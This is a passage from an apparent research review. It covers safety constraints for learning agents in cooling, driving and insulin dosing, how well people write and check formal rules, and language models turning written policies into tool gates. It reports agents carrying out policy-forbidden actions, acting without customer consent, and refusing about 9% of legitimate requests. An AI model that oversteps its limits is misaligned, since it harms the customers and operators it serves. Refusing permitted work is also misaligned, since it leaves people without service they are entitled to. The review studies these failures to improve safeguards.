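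Meta has taken a similar approach with a smaller task. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an agent that has controlled the airflow at one group of data centres since 2021. Separate controls handle temperature, which must stay between 18°C and 30°C, and humidity, which must stay between 13% and 80%. The agent learned in a physics simulator because trying actions at random on live servers could overheat them. It reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within their limits. By 2024, Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

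Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did use penalties. They ran an agent for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy fell by 14% to 21%, and they observed no safety violations. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cool air to the servers, the reward included the penalty

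β · ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

where T is the temperature, ρ is the limit and β is a weight. With temperatures in degrees Celsius and β = 1, the penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit, and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The agent therefore starts to lose reward before it breaks the rule. After consulting engineers at the site, the researchers added a similar penalty on the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit.

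This may not contradict the view that penalties are a poor way to enforce a limit, because the agent had little freedom to exploit them. Training also kept its actions close to those in the records, which came from cautious conventional controllers. The operator extended the agent's control gradually, from four of the 11 cooling units to six and then to all of them.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, an agent for the chilled-water valves in hotels. It currently runs on 104 units in "shadow" mode, which means it records its recommendations but does not carry them out. Once it takes control, fixed rules that no learned component can change will limit each valve to moving 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a valve will take 50 minutes to open fully.

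That protects the plant from sudden changes, but it does not keep a guest's room cool. Comfort is only a term in the reward, where mistakes are easy to make. Ali and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for using less energy than its target could simply close the valve and leave guests uncomfortable. They also let the agent take over once its predicted violation rate is below 40%, which seems lenient for a safety check.

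Real deployments are still rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. Energy savings are also hard to compare because each team measured them against a different controller.

### Driving: how far behind is far enough?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought it hopeless to prove safety by road testing alone. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning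 software.

No rule can prevent every accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never *causes* one. It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
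5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The formula describes what happens when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes time to react, perhaps while still speeding up, and then brakes at only its guaranteed minimum rate. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour.

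| Assumption | Symbol | Value | Effect on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rear car reacts within this time | ρ | 0.5 s | +10.0 m travelled at the original speed |
| Until it reacts, it accelerates by no more than this | a | 2 m/s² | +0.25 m, and its speed rises to 21 m/s |
| It then brakes at least this hard | b_r | 4 m/s² | +55.1 m to stop |
| The front car brakes no harder than this | b_f | 8 m/s² | −25.0 m, which the front car covers while stopping |

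The minimum distance is 40.4 metres. The formula also assumes that the front car does not reverse and that both cars stay in the same lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give separate definitions for cars that approach each other.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |
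| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Reaction takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Both cars travel at 30 m/s | 79.1 m |

The two-second rule gives a gap of 40 metres at 20 metres per second, almost exactly what RSS requires. At 30 metres per second, it gives 60 metres, about 19 less than RSS requires, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

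RSS pairs this distance with a *proper response*, which defines what the car must do once the gap becomes too small. For the first ρ seconds, the car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not set off.

The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it has only just fallen below the minimum, so the proper response is enough to avoid a collision. That episode ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument applies to the next episode. In the terms used for shields, the formula separates states where the car can still stop in time from states where it may be too late.

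### What the proof leaves open

The main criticism of RSS is that nobody knows the right values for its parameters. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) list reasons why a car may brake less well than expected, including worn or overheated brakes, cold tyres, puddles, bends and downhill slopes. The car in front may also brake better than expected, perhaps because its owner has fitted better tyres. This criticism came partly from inside Intel, where Weast worked. Intel funded the research and was using RSS in its test vehicles with Mobileye.

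Their calculations show how much the values matter. Both cars travel at 25 metres per second, and the reaction time is half a second. Braking is measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), and each cell gives the worst case for its range.

| Front car's braking | Rear car: 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car: 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car: 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 g | 621.0 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m |
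| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

The left-hand column is for ice. A car that had to be safe in all of these conditions at once would leave more than 700 metres in front of it on a dry summer road, and other drivers would keep filling the gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Assuming that the front car can brake harder makes the model safer but the driving more timid, and in the extreme the car must treat every moving vehicle as stationary. They argue that regulators should choose the compromise, with different values for wet or icy roads. This is a good answer to who should decide, but the car must still recognise ice to apply the right value.

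Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as "dry, flat motorway at about 55 miles per hour", each with its own distance proven safe. The uncertainty then lies in whether the car has chosen the right category. Prior knowledge can help it choose. For example, a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather could switch to a category for icy roads before it detects any ice. They acknowledge that this does not remove the risk, but it separates the proof for each category from the uncertain choice between categories.

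They also found a flaw in the formula. It compares where the two vehicles come to rest, so it can miss a collision on the way. Suppose a car that can brake at 6 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can brake at no more than 3 m/s², with the other values as before. The car would stop well before the lorry does, so the original formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the lorry brakes first, and the gap shrinks by 0.6 metres during the car's reaction time and by another metre before the car has slowed to the lorry's speed. The corrected formula therefore requires about 1.7 metres. The error is small here, but the rule's main attraction is its proof, and the original proof assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes.

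RSS has drawn two other objections. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof requires every road user, not just the automated car, to meet certain constraints. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would accept this, since they claim only that there would be no accidents if everyone complied. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, adds that the proper responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use. A planner can avoid most of these responses by keeping more than the minimum gap.

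Regulators have not settled the values. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, but it does not prescribe values for them or require RSS.

### Turning traffic law into formulas

RSS starts from common sense and the legal duty to take reasonable care, while other work starts from the text of traffic law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translates German rules for dual carriageways into formal ones. The main difficulty was gaps in the regulations, especially in the predicates. For example, German law requires a driver to keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but doesn't specify how hard that vehicle might brake. Someone has to choose a braking rate before a program can test the rule.

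The researchers refined their predicates by checking them against recordings of real traffic, and found that people break the formal rules to varying extents. A count of violations is hard to interpret because the driver may have broken the law, or the formula may be stricter than the law. The researchers planned to separate these cases and have legal experts check their analysis.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measures how far people depart from traffic rules in Waymo's recorded journeys. Drivers often broke the speed limit. The paper concludes that automated vehicles need knowledge of human behaviour as well as fixed rules to drive flexibly. They may need it for merging or giving way, but common behaviour is not necessarily safe. A program that inferred its constraints from these drivers would probably learn a speed limit above the legal one.

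*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) covers later, broader research, including temporal-logic versions of rules for motorways and intersections, methods for handling legal exceptions, and a language model that translates traffic rules into logic.

### Medicine: caps on insulin

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too little leaves glucose high, which causes damage over time, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. A cap on the dose is therefore an obvious safety rule and easy for a program to check, but it is hard to choose the right cap.

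*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes GLUCOSE, a system that recommends an hourly insulin dose for hospital patients. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, medication and the previous four hours of glucose readings. The recommended doses are whole numbers of units, up to 10 per hour.

The researchers applied the same maximum to the recorded doses in the training data, which could distort what the system learns. If a doctor gave 14 units and the data show 10, the system will attribute the effect of 14 units to a dose of 10.

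*Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* covers insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. It caps the dose at 0.09 units per minute, or 5.4 units per hour. The researchers took this cap from the highest rate in six patients' records and applied it regardless of a patient's weight. That rate is weak evidence of the highest safe dose, because it might have been a mistake, or it might be too low for a heavier patient who needs more.

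The same system also shows how much a safety rule may have to make up for a crude reward. With glucose in milligrams per decilitre, the reward is −((G − 120)/120)² when G is between 80 and 180, and −10 everywhere else. A slightly high reading of 190 therefore earns the same −10 as a reading of 40, which is an emergency. Outside the range, the immediate reward doesn't favour the less dangerous side, so preventing overdoses depends largely on the cap.

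*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* bases its reward on a clinical risk index. The usual formula for that index gives a risk of about 36 at a glucose reading of 40 mg/dL and about 10 at 190 mg/dL. A separate module then adjusts each insulin dose according to the current glucose level and its trend.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a design closer to the cooling trial's. The agent proposes a dose from a fixed list, a neural network predicts its effect on glucose, and the system corrects the dose if the forecast looks unsafe. Fixed rules then enforce the hard physiological limits without relying on the forecast being right.

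Timing can be as important as size. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a simulated test environment in which an agent recommends both insulin doses and meals. Its rules, which the researchers based on clinical practice, include these:

- At least 60 minutes must pass between one extra dose of insulin and the next, and between one meal and the next.
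- The simulator may block a meal when glucose is 200 or higher.

The first rule limits how quickly doses can build up, but insulin typically acts for several hours, so three permitted doses an hour apart can still overlap. The same interval could be too strict for food, because the usual advice for low blood sugar is to eat some carbohydrate, check again after about 15 minutes, and repeat if necessary. Taken literally, the rule would block the second snack. The simulator allows the intervals to vary between patients, which might help if someone sets them with this case in mind.

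Refusing an insulin dose is also less clearly safe than refusing a refund, because a patient without insulin is harmed too. The simulator prevents the worst of this harm by delivering a background dose every minute, whatever the agent does. Its simulated patients also always follow the advice, apart from small random errors in the amounts. Real patients forget doses and misjudge meals, so good results in the simulator would not show that the rules are adequate at home.

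### Who can correct a bad limit?

| System | Who chose the limits | What they measure | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling trial in two buildings | Facility managers, Trane and the researchers | Settings and sensor readings | The same people, during the trial |
| Data centre in China | Researchers, advised by site engineers | Air temperatures | Researchers, by retraining the agent |
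| Following distance in RSS | Mobileye wrote the formula and wants regulators to set the values | Speeds and distance | Regulators, if they adopt it |
| Insulin cap from six patients | Researchers, using past doses | Rate of infusion | Researchers, in the program |

The insulin caps limit the dose the agent can give, but the harm depends on the patient's glucose. A cap is easy to enforce because it applies directly to the agent's action, but a permitted dose can still be too large for someone who has not eaten. RSS limits the gap between cars, which is more closely tied to the harm. In the cooling trial, experts set limits on both the agent's actions and the sensor readings. The limits on sensor readings caused more difficulty because the agent had to predict those readings.

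The people in the cooling trial also had the best chance to notice mistakes in the rules. They could see every day what the old controller did and ask why the agent could not do the same. A wrong assumption about how hard other cars can brake may go unnoticed for years, because drivers rarely brake that hard. A dose cap that is too low is also hard to notice, because the agent never gives the larger doses that might have been better.

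The form of a rule affects how quickly people can correct it. In the cooling trial, the networks predicted a temperature and a separate step compared it with the limit, so if a manager lowered the limit from 45°F to 44°F, the agent could obey the new limit at its next decision. In the Chinese data centre, the limit was part of the reward, so an engineer who wanted a cooler aisle would have to retrain the agent.

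## How accurately do people write and check rules?

In the cooling trial, the old controller's behaviour exposed mistakes in the limits. Without such a comparison, people have to write the rule correctly or notice for themselves that it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this in a handful of experiments. The participants were mostly online workers, students and computer scientists rather than people writing rules for their own field, and they made many mistakes.

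### Choosing hints for a children's game

The most direct evidence comes from Riddle Books, the game in which children draw diagrams of word problems. If John has 6 apples and 4 grapes, the child draws one block for the apples, one for the grapes, and a bracket around both for the total. A hint is unsafe if it would mislead the child, for example by asking for a block that is already in the diagram.

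The early trial showed each new hint only in the state it was written for, so it allowed about 100 of the 54,000 possible hint-state pairs, or 0.2%. At least about 440 states would have had no new hint, and a learning agent cannot find out which hint works best in a state if it has only one to try. This helps explain the poor results, though the hints may also have been weak.

Mandel and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to decide where else each hint would be safe. Each worker saw a child's diagram and a hint, and answered yes or no. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020) explain in *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, a longer account of the work, that very few educators know this game well and that the task seemed to need only basic English and mathematics. Each batch included one diagram-hint pair known to be safe, and the researchers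 discarded the answers of anyone who rejected it.

Only 27% of the hints that workers approved were safe. Giving workers nearly three times as much training made no difference. Workers who saw many questions with the answers supplied may have mistaken the whole exercise for practice, or some people may not be trainable for this task.

Two changes seemed to help. The researchers added a trick question, a "hint" that congratulated the worker on having only a few questions left. It could never help a child, so they excluded anyone who approved it. They also required workers to explain a "yes" in at least eight words, but not a "no".

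| Experiment | Method | Approved pairs judged | Share that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 37 | 27% |
| 1 | More training | 28 | 25% |
| 1 | Trick question | 9 | 61% |
| 2 | Trick question | 23 | 30% |
| 2 | Trick question, explain each "yes" | 15 | 87% |
| 3 | Trick question, explain each "yes" | 11 | 73% |
| 3 | Trick question, explain every answer | 37 | 45% |
| 4 | Trick question | 98 | 24% |
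| 4 | Written rules | 102 | 41% |

The trick question alone gave 61%, 30% and 24% in three nearly identical experiments, so these figures are unstable. The 87% is 13 of 15 hints. In the third experiment, the difference between 73% and 45% could be due to chance.

The effect on how often people said yes is much clearer. Workers who had to explain only their approvals approved 10.3% of pairs, compared with 32.5% for those who had to explain every answer. In the first group, a worker in a hurry can avoid writing anything by saying no. A bias toward saying no is sensible in a safety check, but a strong enough bias would recreate the trial in which the game could hardly show any hints. The study does not measure how many safe hints the workers rejected, because the researchers judged only the "yes" answers.

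In the last experiment, some workers wrote rules instead of judging cases. For each hint, they completed the sentence "The action applies to a state if …" from menus of eight kinds of predicate. They could also view example diagrams that their rule included or excluded. Mandel and colleagues spent about $109 on each method. The rules were more precise than the case-by-case judgments, at 41% against 24%. Rules from seven workers allowed 1,246 pairs, while 26 workers judging case by case approved 269.

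However, if the judged samples are typical, the rules let through about 735 unsafe pairs despite their higher precision, compared with about 204 for the case-by-case judgements. A mistake in a rule applies to every state the rule covers. With only seven authors, one careless or talented person could have changed the result. Workers also chose which job to take, and those who picked the harder one may have been more capable to begin with.

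The first author alone decided which approvals were correct. He did not know which method had produced each answer, which guards against favouritism, but he could still have made mistakes. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that even their best results are not good enough to use directly.

### How far ahead do people look?

An action can be unsafe because it makes harm unavoidable later, like driving towards a wall too fast to stop. Mandel and colleagues tested whether people notice this by asking 299 online workers about moves in a simple driving game, where hitting a roadblock destroys the car. The ranges below cover three groups: workers who would lose pay if they wrongly approved a move, workers told that someone else would lose pay instead, and workers with no money at stake.

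| Move | Workers who called it safe |
|---|---|
| Straight into a roadblock | 2–5% |
| Onto a one-way road that ends at a roadblock | 1–2% |
| Onto a one-way road to a junction where every exit leads to a roadblock | 3–6% |
| The same, but with one more junction on the way | 40–51% |
| Onto ice, with a 25% chance of a crash | 25–39% |
| Onto a road with several icy patches, with a 1.2% chance of a crash | 38–46% |

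Mandel and colleagues conclude that people are inclined and able to think about long-term harm. The first three rows support this, but the fourth is worrying. When workers had to consider just one more junction, close to half approved a move that made a crash certain.

In the last two rows, most workers rejected both icy routes, which shows caution. But the second route was about one-twentieth as risky as the first, and the share who accepted it was only 7 to 14 percentage points higher. The workers had to estimate the odds from a map, so they may have struggled with the arithmetic. Either way, it seems unwise to ask people for a risk limit without showing them what different limits would mean in practice.

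### Checking a rule that someone else wrote

Mandel and colleagues suggest that experts could confirm other people's rules instead of writing their own. That would save time, but only if experts can recognise a bad rule.

In *STL* (short for both "signal temporal logic" and "surprisingly tricky logic"), Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how accurately 62 adults could check rules. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a system does. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a rule that limited the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some plan that obeyed it would lose, or no plan could obey it.

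On average, they answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Random guessing among the three answers would have given about 33%. But half of the rules in the test were good, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants did tend to approve. They were usually right about good rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. An invented rule shows how this can happen:

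F[0,20] (at_flag) and G[0,10] (distance_to_guard > 1)

One rule requires the player to reach the flag within 20 steps and stay more than one square from the guard for the first 10. This allows the player to reach the flag at step 12 and run into the guard at step 15. But a route that obeys the rule and gets the player home safely is easy to picture, and Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking. This habit is dangerous in a safety review, where the reviewer's job is to find plans that obey the rule and still do harm.

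The notation does not seem to be the main obstacle to accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between questions that gave the rule as a formula, as a decision tree or in English, although participants preferred the English. The engineers on the aircraft engine project who found structured English clearer may therefore have been no better at finding mistakes in it than in other notations.

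People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. This finding is tentative because the group had only 13 people. If it holds, a specialist's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second check. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes a system's behaviour understandable to people. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

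A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to make people check rules more carefully. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three routes that obeyed a rule and won before they could approve it, or one route that obeyed it and lost before they could reject it. For one group, a program also checked whether each route obeyed the rule.

| Group | Correct answers |
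|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% |

The differences are not statistically significant. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50%, and the scores do not show that people had improved since the first study. Another weakness of the exercise is that three winning routes do not prove that a rule is good, since a single losing route is enough to prove that it is bad. Making everyone search for a losing route first might have worked better.

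A simpler language may help people with simpler tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without special training used a guided interface to search for moments in an agent's behaviour. Most quickly learned the interface's simple temporal language, but some had trouble with the part that expresses constraints. Finding an example of a behaviour is also easier than deciding whether a rule excludes every harmful behaviour.

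The problem remains when a language model writes the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that someone without training cannot easily tell whether a valid formula matches the original requirement. It proposes short explanations that link each part of the formula to the English, and timeline diagrams of the formula. An explanation might reveal a mistranslation, but it probably won't be enough to show that a correctly translated rule is itself bad, since the participants who read rules in plain English did no better than the others.

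### Two mistakes in writing temporal logic

Writing a formula is harder than reading one. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which treats time as a sequence of steps rather than measuring it in seconds. They began the study after hearing a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the notation at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the subject, noticed the mistake.

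The participants were students on a university logic course and researchers who had used the notation before. The table shows how often each group made a mistake.

| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". One question asked for a formula for this sentence: whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next step and on again in the step after that. With X for "in the next step", a correct answer is

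G (red → (X ¬red and XX red))

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. Suppose the light is off at first and then stays on forever. This breaks the rule at the second step, because the light is on and does not go off. But the shorter formula allows it, because the light is off at the first step. A drone rule with the same mistake would apply only at take-off.

The other mistake concerns "eventually". The task was to say that the red light is on in exactly one step, which need not be the first. Several people wrote

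F (red and X G ¬red)

They seem to have read this as "the first time the light comes on, it then stays off". But F means only that there is some step at which the rest is true. If the light goes on, off, on, and then off forever, the formula is true at the third step, so it accepts a light that came on twice. A correct version is

¬red U (red and X G ¬red)

The correct formula turns the light on for exactly one step. For a pump that should give a patient exactly one dose, the wrong formula would allow one or more doses, as long as they eventually stopped. Twelve students in the first group, three in the second, and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

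Both formulas allow too much, and *Right or Wrong* (2024) found a similar pattern among novices learning to write formal models of software. They got 37% of the simplest type of property right, and did worse when a property involved time or words like "every". On these harder properties, their wrong answers often allowed too much. A rule that allows too much may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, whereas people usually complain about one that forbids too much.

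These error rates may not apply to real projects. The students all came from one university, the questions were about abstract lights or a toy train, and participants could not test their formulas before answering. A tool that displays sequences a formula allows would probably expose both of the mistakes above, if the writer recognised the unwanted sequence.

### What about experts?

The closest thing to a study of professionals is *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), which is about rewards rather than rules. Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the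 four combinations of hunger and thirst.

More than half of them (53%) chose rewards that would make the best strategy something other than the task. One participant's choices look reasonable:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The participant ranked the conditions from worst to best, treating thirst as worse than hunger. But under these rewards, the best strategy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent earns 0.3 for almost every step there, although it is always hungry. The food can be nine steps away, and the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on a trip that long. If it does, it cannot eat and loses 1 for every step back to the water.

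Of the 30 participants, 83% judged how good each condition was in isolation, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Someone who sets costs for a constrained Markov decision process could easily make the same mistake, because the budget limits the total cost over an episode. In the easier layout, with food and water close together, 83% of participants had rewards that matched the task, but only 47% did when food and water were as far apart as possible. A designer who tested only the easier layout would have missed many of the failures.

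Practitioners rely heavily on trial and error to design rewards. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way, as had all eight teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more systematic check, a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences between different behaviours, but warns that the score may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person really believes.

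These participants knew about learning agents but were not experts in the field where an agent would work. None of the experiments tested doctors, plant managers or driving instructors on safety rules for their own work, and such tests seem to be rare, if they exist at all. The cooling trial provides some indirect evidence, since people who knew the plants well still helped write limits that needed correcting.

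Experts would probably avoid some of the mistakes in the Riddle Books study, because a teacher should recognise a misleading hint more reliably than an online worker. Their expertise seems less likely to help with temporal logic, where even researchers who had used the notation got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. Mandel and colleagues point out that experts also get tired and lose concentration, so trick questions might be useful for them too. A hospital could add a few dosing rules with known errors to a review and count how many its clinicians catch.

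## How well do language models turn written policies into enforceable rules?

Companies usually write their rules in prose, and agents that only read those rules often break them. A gate can enforce the rules only once someone has turned them into tests a program can run. Writing those tests takes someone who knows both the policy and the tools, so several teams have tried giving the job to a language model.

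Language models save a lot of work in turning written policies into enforceable rules, but they also write some rules that a person would not. One such rule was circular, because it stopped an agent from verifying a customer's identity until the agent had already verified it.

### How often do agents break a policy they have read?

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a policy and then sent it requests that would violate the policy, such as a transfer above a limit. The model carried out at least one forbidden action in 13% to 15% of these conversations. It also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

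Much of the other evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Yu and colleagues found the 66.3% violation rate at its airline desk. At its retail desk, 30.8% of 611 changes to records broke a rule.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models on the same benchmark and found a forbidden change in only 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2%. This rate looks much lower than the first study's, probably mainly because it leaves out changes made without the customer's explicit "yes", the most common violation in that study. Sankar and colleagues could not check for these in their recordings, so their 2% is a minimum. Many of the violations on this benchmark therefore seem to come from agents that act without asking.

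Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested a more basic skill. A model reads a policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then lists every rule that the conversation broke. There are 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The researchers score the lists in three ways:

- *Exact match* is the share of cases in which the model lists all the broken rules and no others.
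- *Rule matching rate* gives partial credit by averaging the results at four pass marks: 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. At 70%, the model may miss up to 30% of the broken rules and wrongly list up to the same number.
- *Rule disagreement rate* is the number of rules missed or wrongly listed, divided by the number that appear in the model's list, the answer key or both. Lower is better.

Suppose a conversation breaks six rules, and the model finds five of them and adds one that was not broken. This is not an exact match. The model's answer passes the 70% and 80% thresholds but fails those at 90% and 100%, so the matching rate is 50%. The disagreement rate is 2/7, or 29%.

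The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which had the highest average matching rate of the ten general-purpose models in the test.

| Policy | Average number of rules | Exact match | Matching rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 70.7% | 10.3% |
| With exceptions and extra conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 56.8% | 15.3% |
| The same kinds of rule, in invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 32.9% | 30.8% |

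When rules were independent, models often mistakenly matched keywords. For example, GPT-5.5 could treat a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed. When policies had exceptions, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked details that ruled it out. When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, its exact-match score on the policies with exceptions rose from 35.3% to 51.5%.

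Exact match gives no credit for partly correct answers, and the answer key is imperfect. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the answers, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the answers over 90% of the time. Newer models may do better. Still, the results support translating a policy once, when people can check the translation, instead of having a model reinterpret the policy before every action.

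### How NOMOS turns a sentence into a rule

NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues, makes four passes over a written policy. The airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" illustrates each pass.

1. **Parse.** A program splits the document into clauses, of which this sentence is one.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes a rule for each clause by choosing a condition from a fixed list and naming the tools to block. Here it blocks `update_reservation_flights` when `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The model does this five times, and only rules that win a majority vote survive.
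3. **Resolve.** A program checks that each proposed rule can work, and repairs or rejects those that cannot. For example, it confirms that the tool exists and that it receives the reservation number, which the condition needs.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the final rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The finished gate makes each decision in microseconds. It relies on tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent cannot get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

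There are two types of rule. A *forbidden* rule blocks a tool while its condition is true, and a *precondition* blocks a tool until its condition is true. When information is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a forbidden rule lets it through, so NOMOS uses preconditions for requirements such as confirmation.

People do a large part of the work, because they have to supply the list of conditions. For the airline, retail and telecom desks, the list contains 34 predicates. Each needs a program that evaluates it and a note of which arguments it reads and which tools can change its result. For example, the airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. A single predicate, `cancellation_ineligible`, covers all four conditions. Whoever programmed it had already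 translated the clause, so the model only had to match the clause to the predicate's name.

### Rules that could not work

Even with this much help, the model made many mistakes. The table shows what happened to every rule it proposed for two of the desks.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed in five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocks a tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for simply looking something up | 5 | 0 |
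| Needs an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for something that no tool can do | 5 | 0 |
| Covers "all tools" when it should name some | 11 | 2 |
| **Total with such defects** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |
| Too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules in the finished gate | 10 | 5 |

The five runs repeat some rules, so the totals of 79 and 53 include duplicates. The rejected rules used real tools and real conditions, and would have run without an error message.

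The most damaging rule came from the retail policy's requirement to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by looking up their user ID from an e-mail address or from a name and postcode. The model blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two that do the lookup. When a customer gives her e-mail address, the agent calls `find_user_id_by_email`, and the gate blocks the call because she is not yet authenticated. The gate blocks the only alternative, `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, for the same reason, so the agent can never help anyone.

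A new employee would understand that "authenticate first" does not apply to authenticating itself, but a program that applies the rule literally would block the authentication tools too. NOMOS repairs the rule by unblocking any tool that could satisfy its condition. The repaired rule still covers ten other tools, including those for cancelling orders and changing addresses. But NOMOS checks each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool that would satisfy the other.

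To see how much the checks matter, Yu and colleagues tested a new set of proposed rules without them. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A stronger language model still proposed unworkable rules. Six of its 91 airline rules needed an argument that the tool lacked. Another rule required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, although the airline desk has no tool to authenticate anyone.

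### A rule that was backwards

Some rules can be enforced but forbid the wrong thing. The telecom policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. During development, the system turned this into a rule against sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every check in the third pass because its tool and condition both exist and it can take effect.

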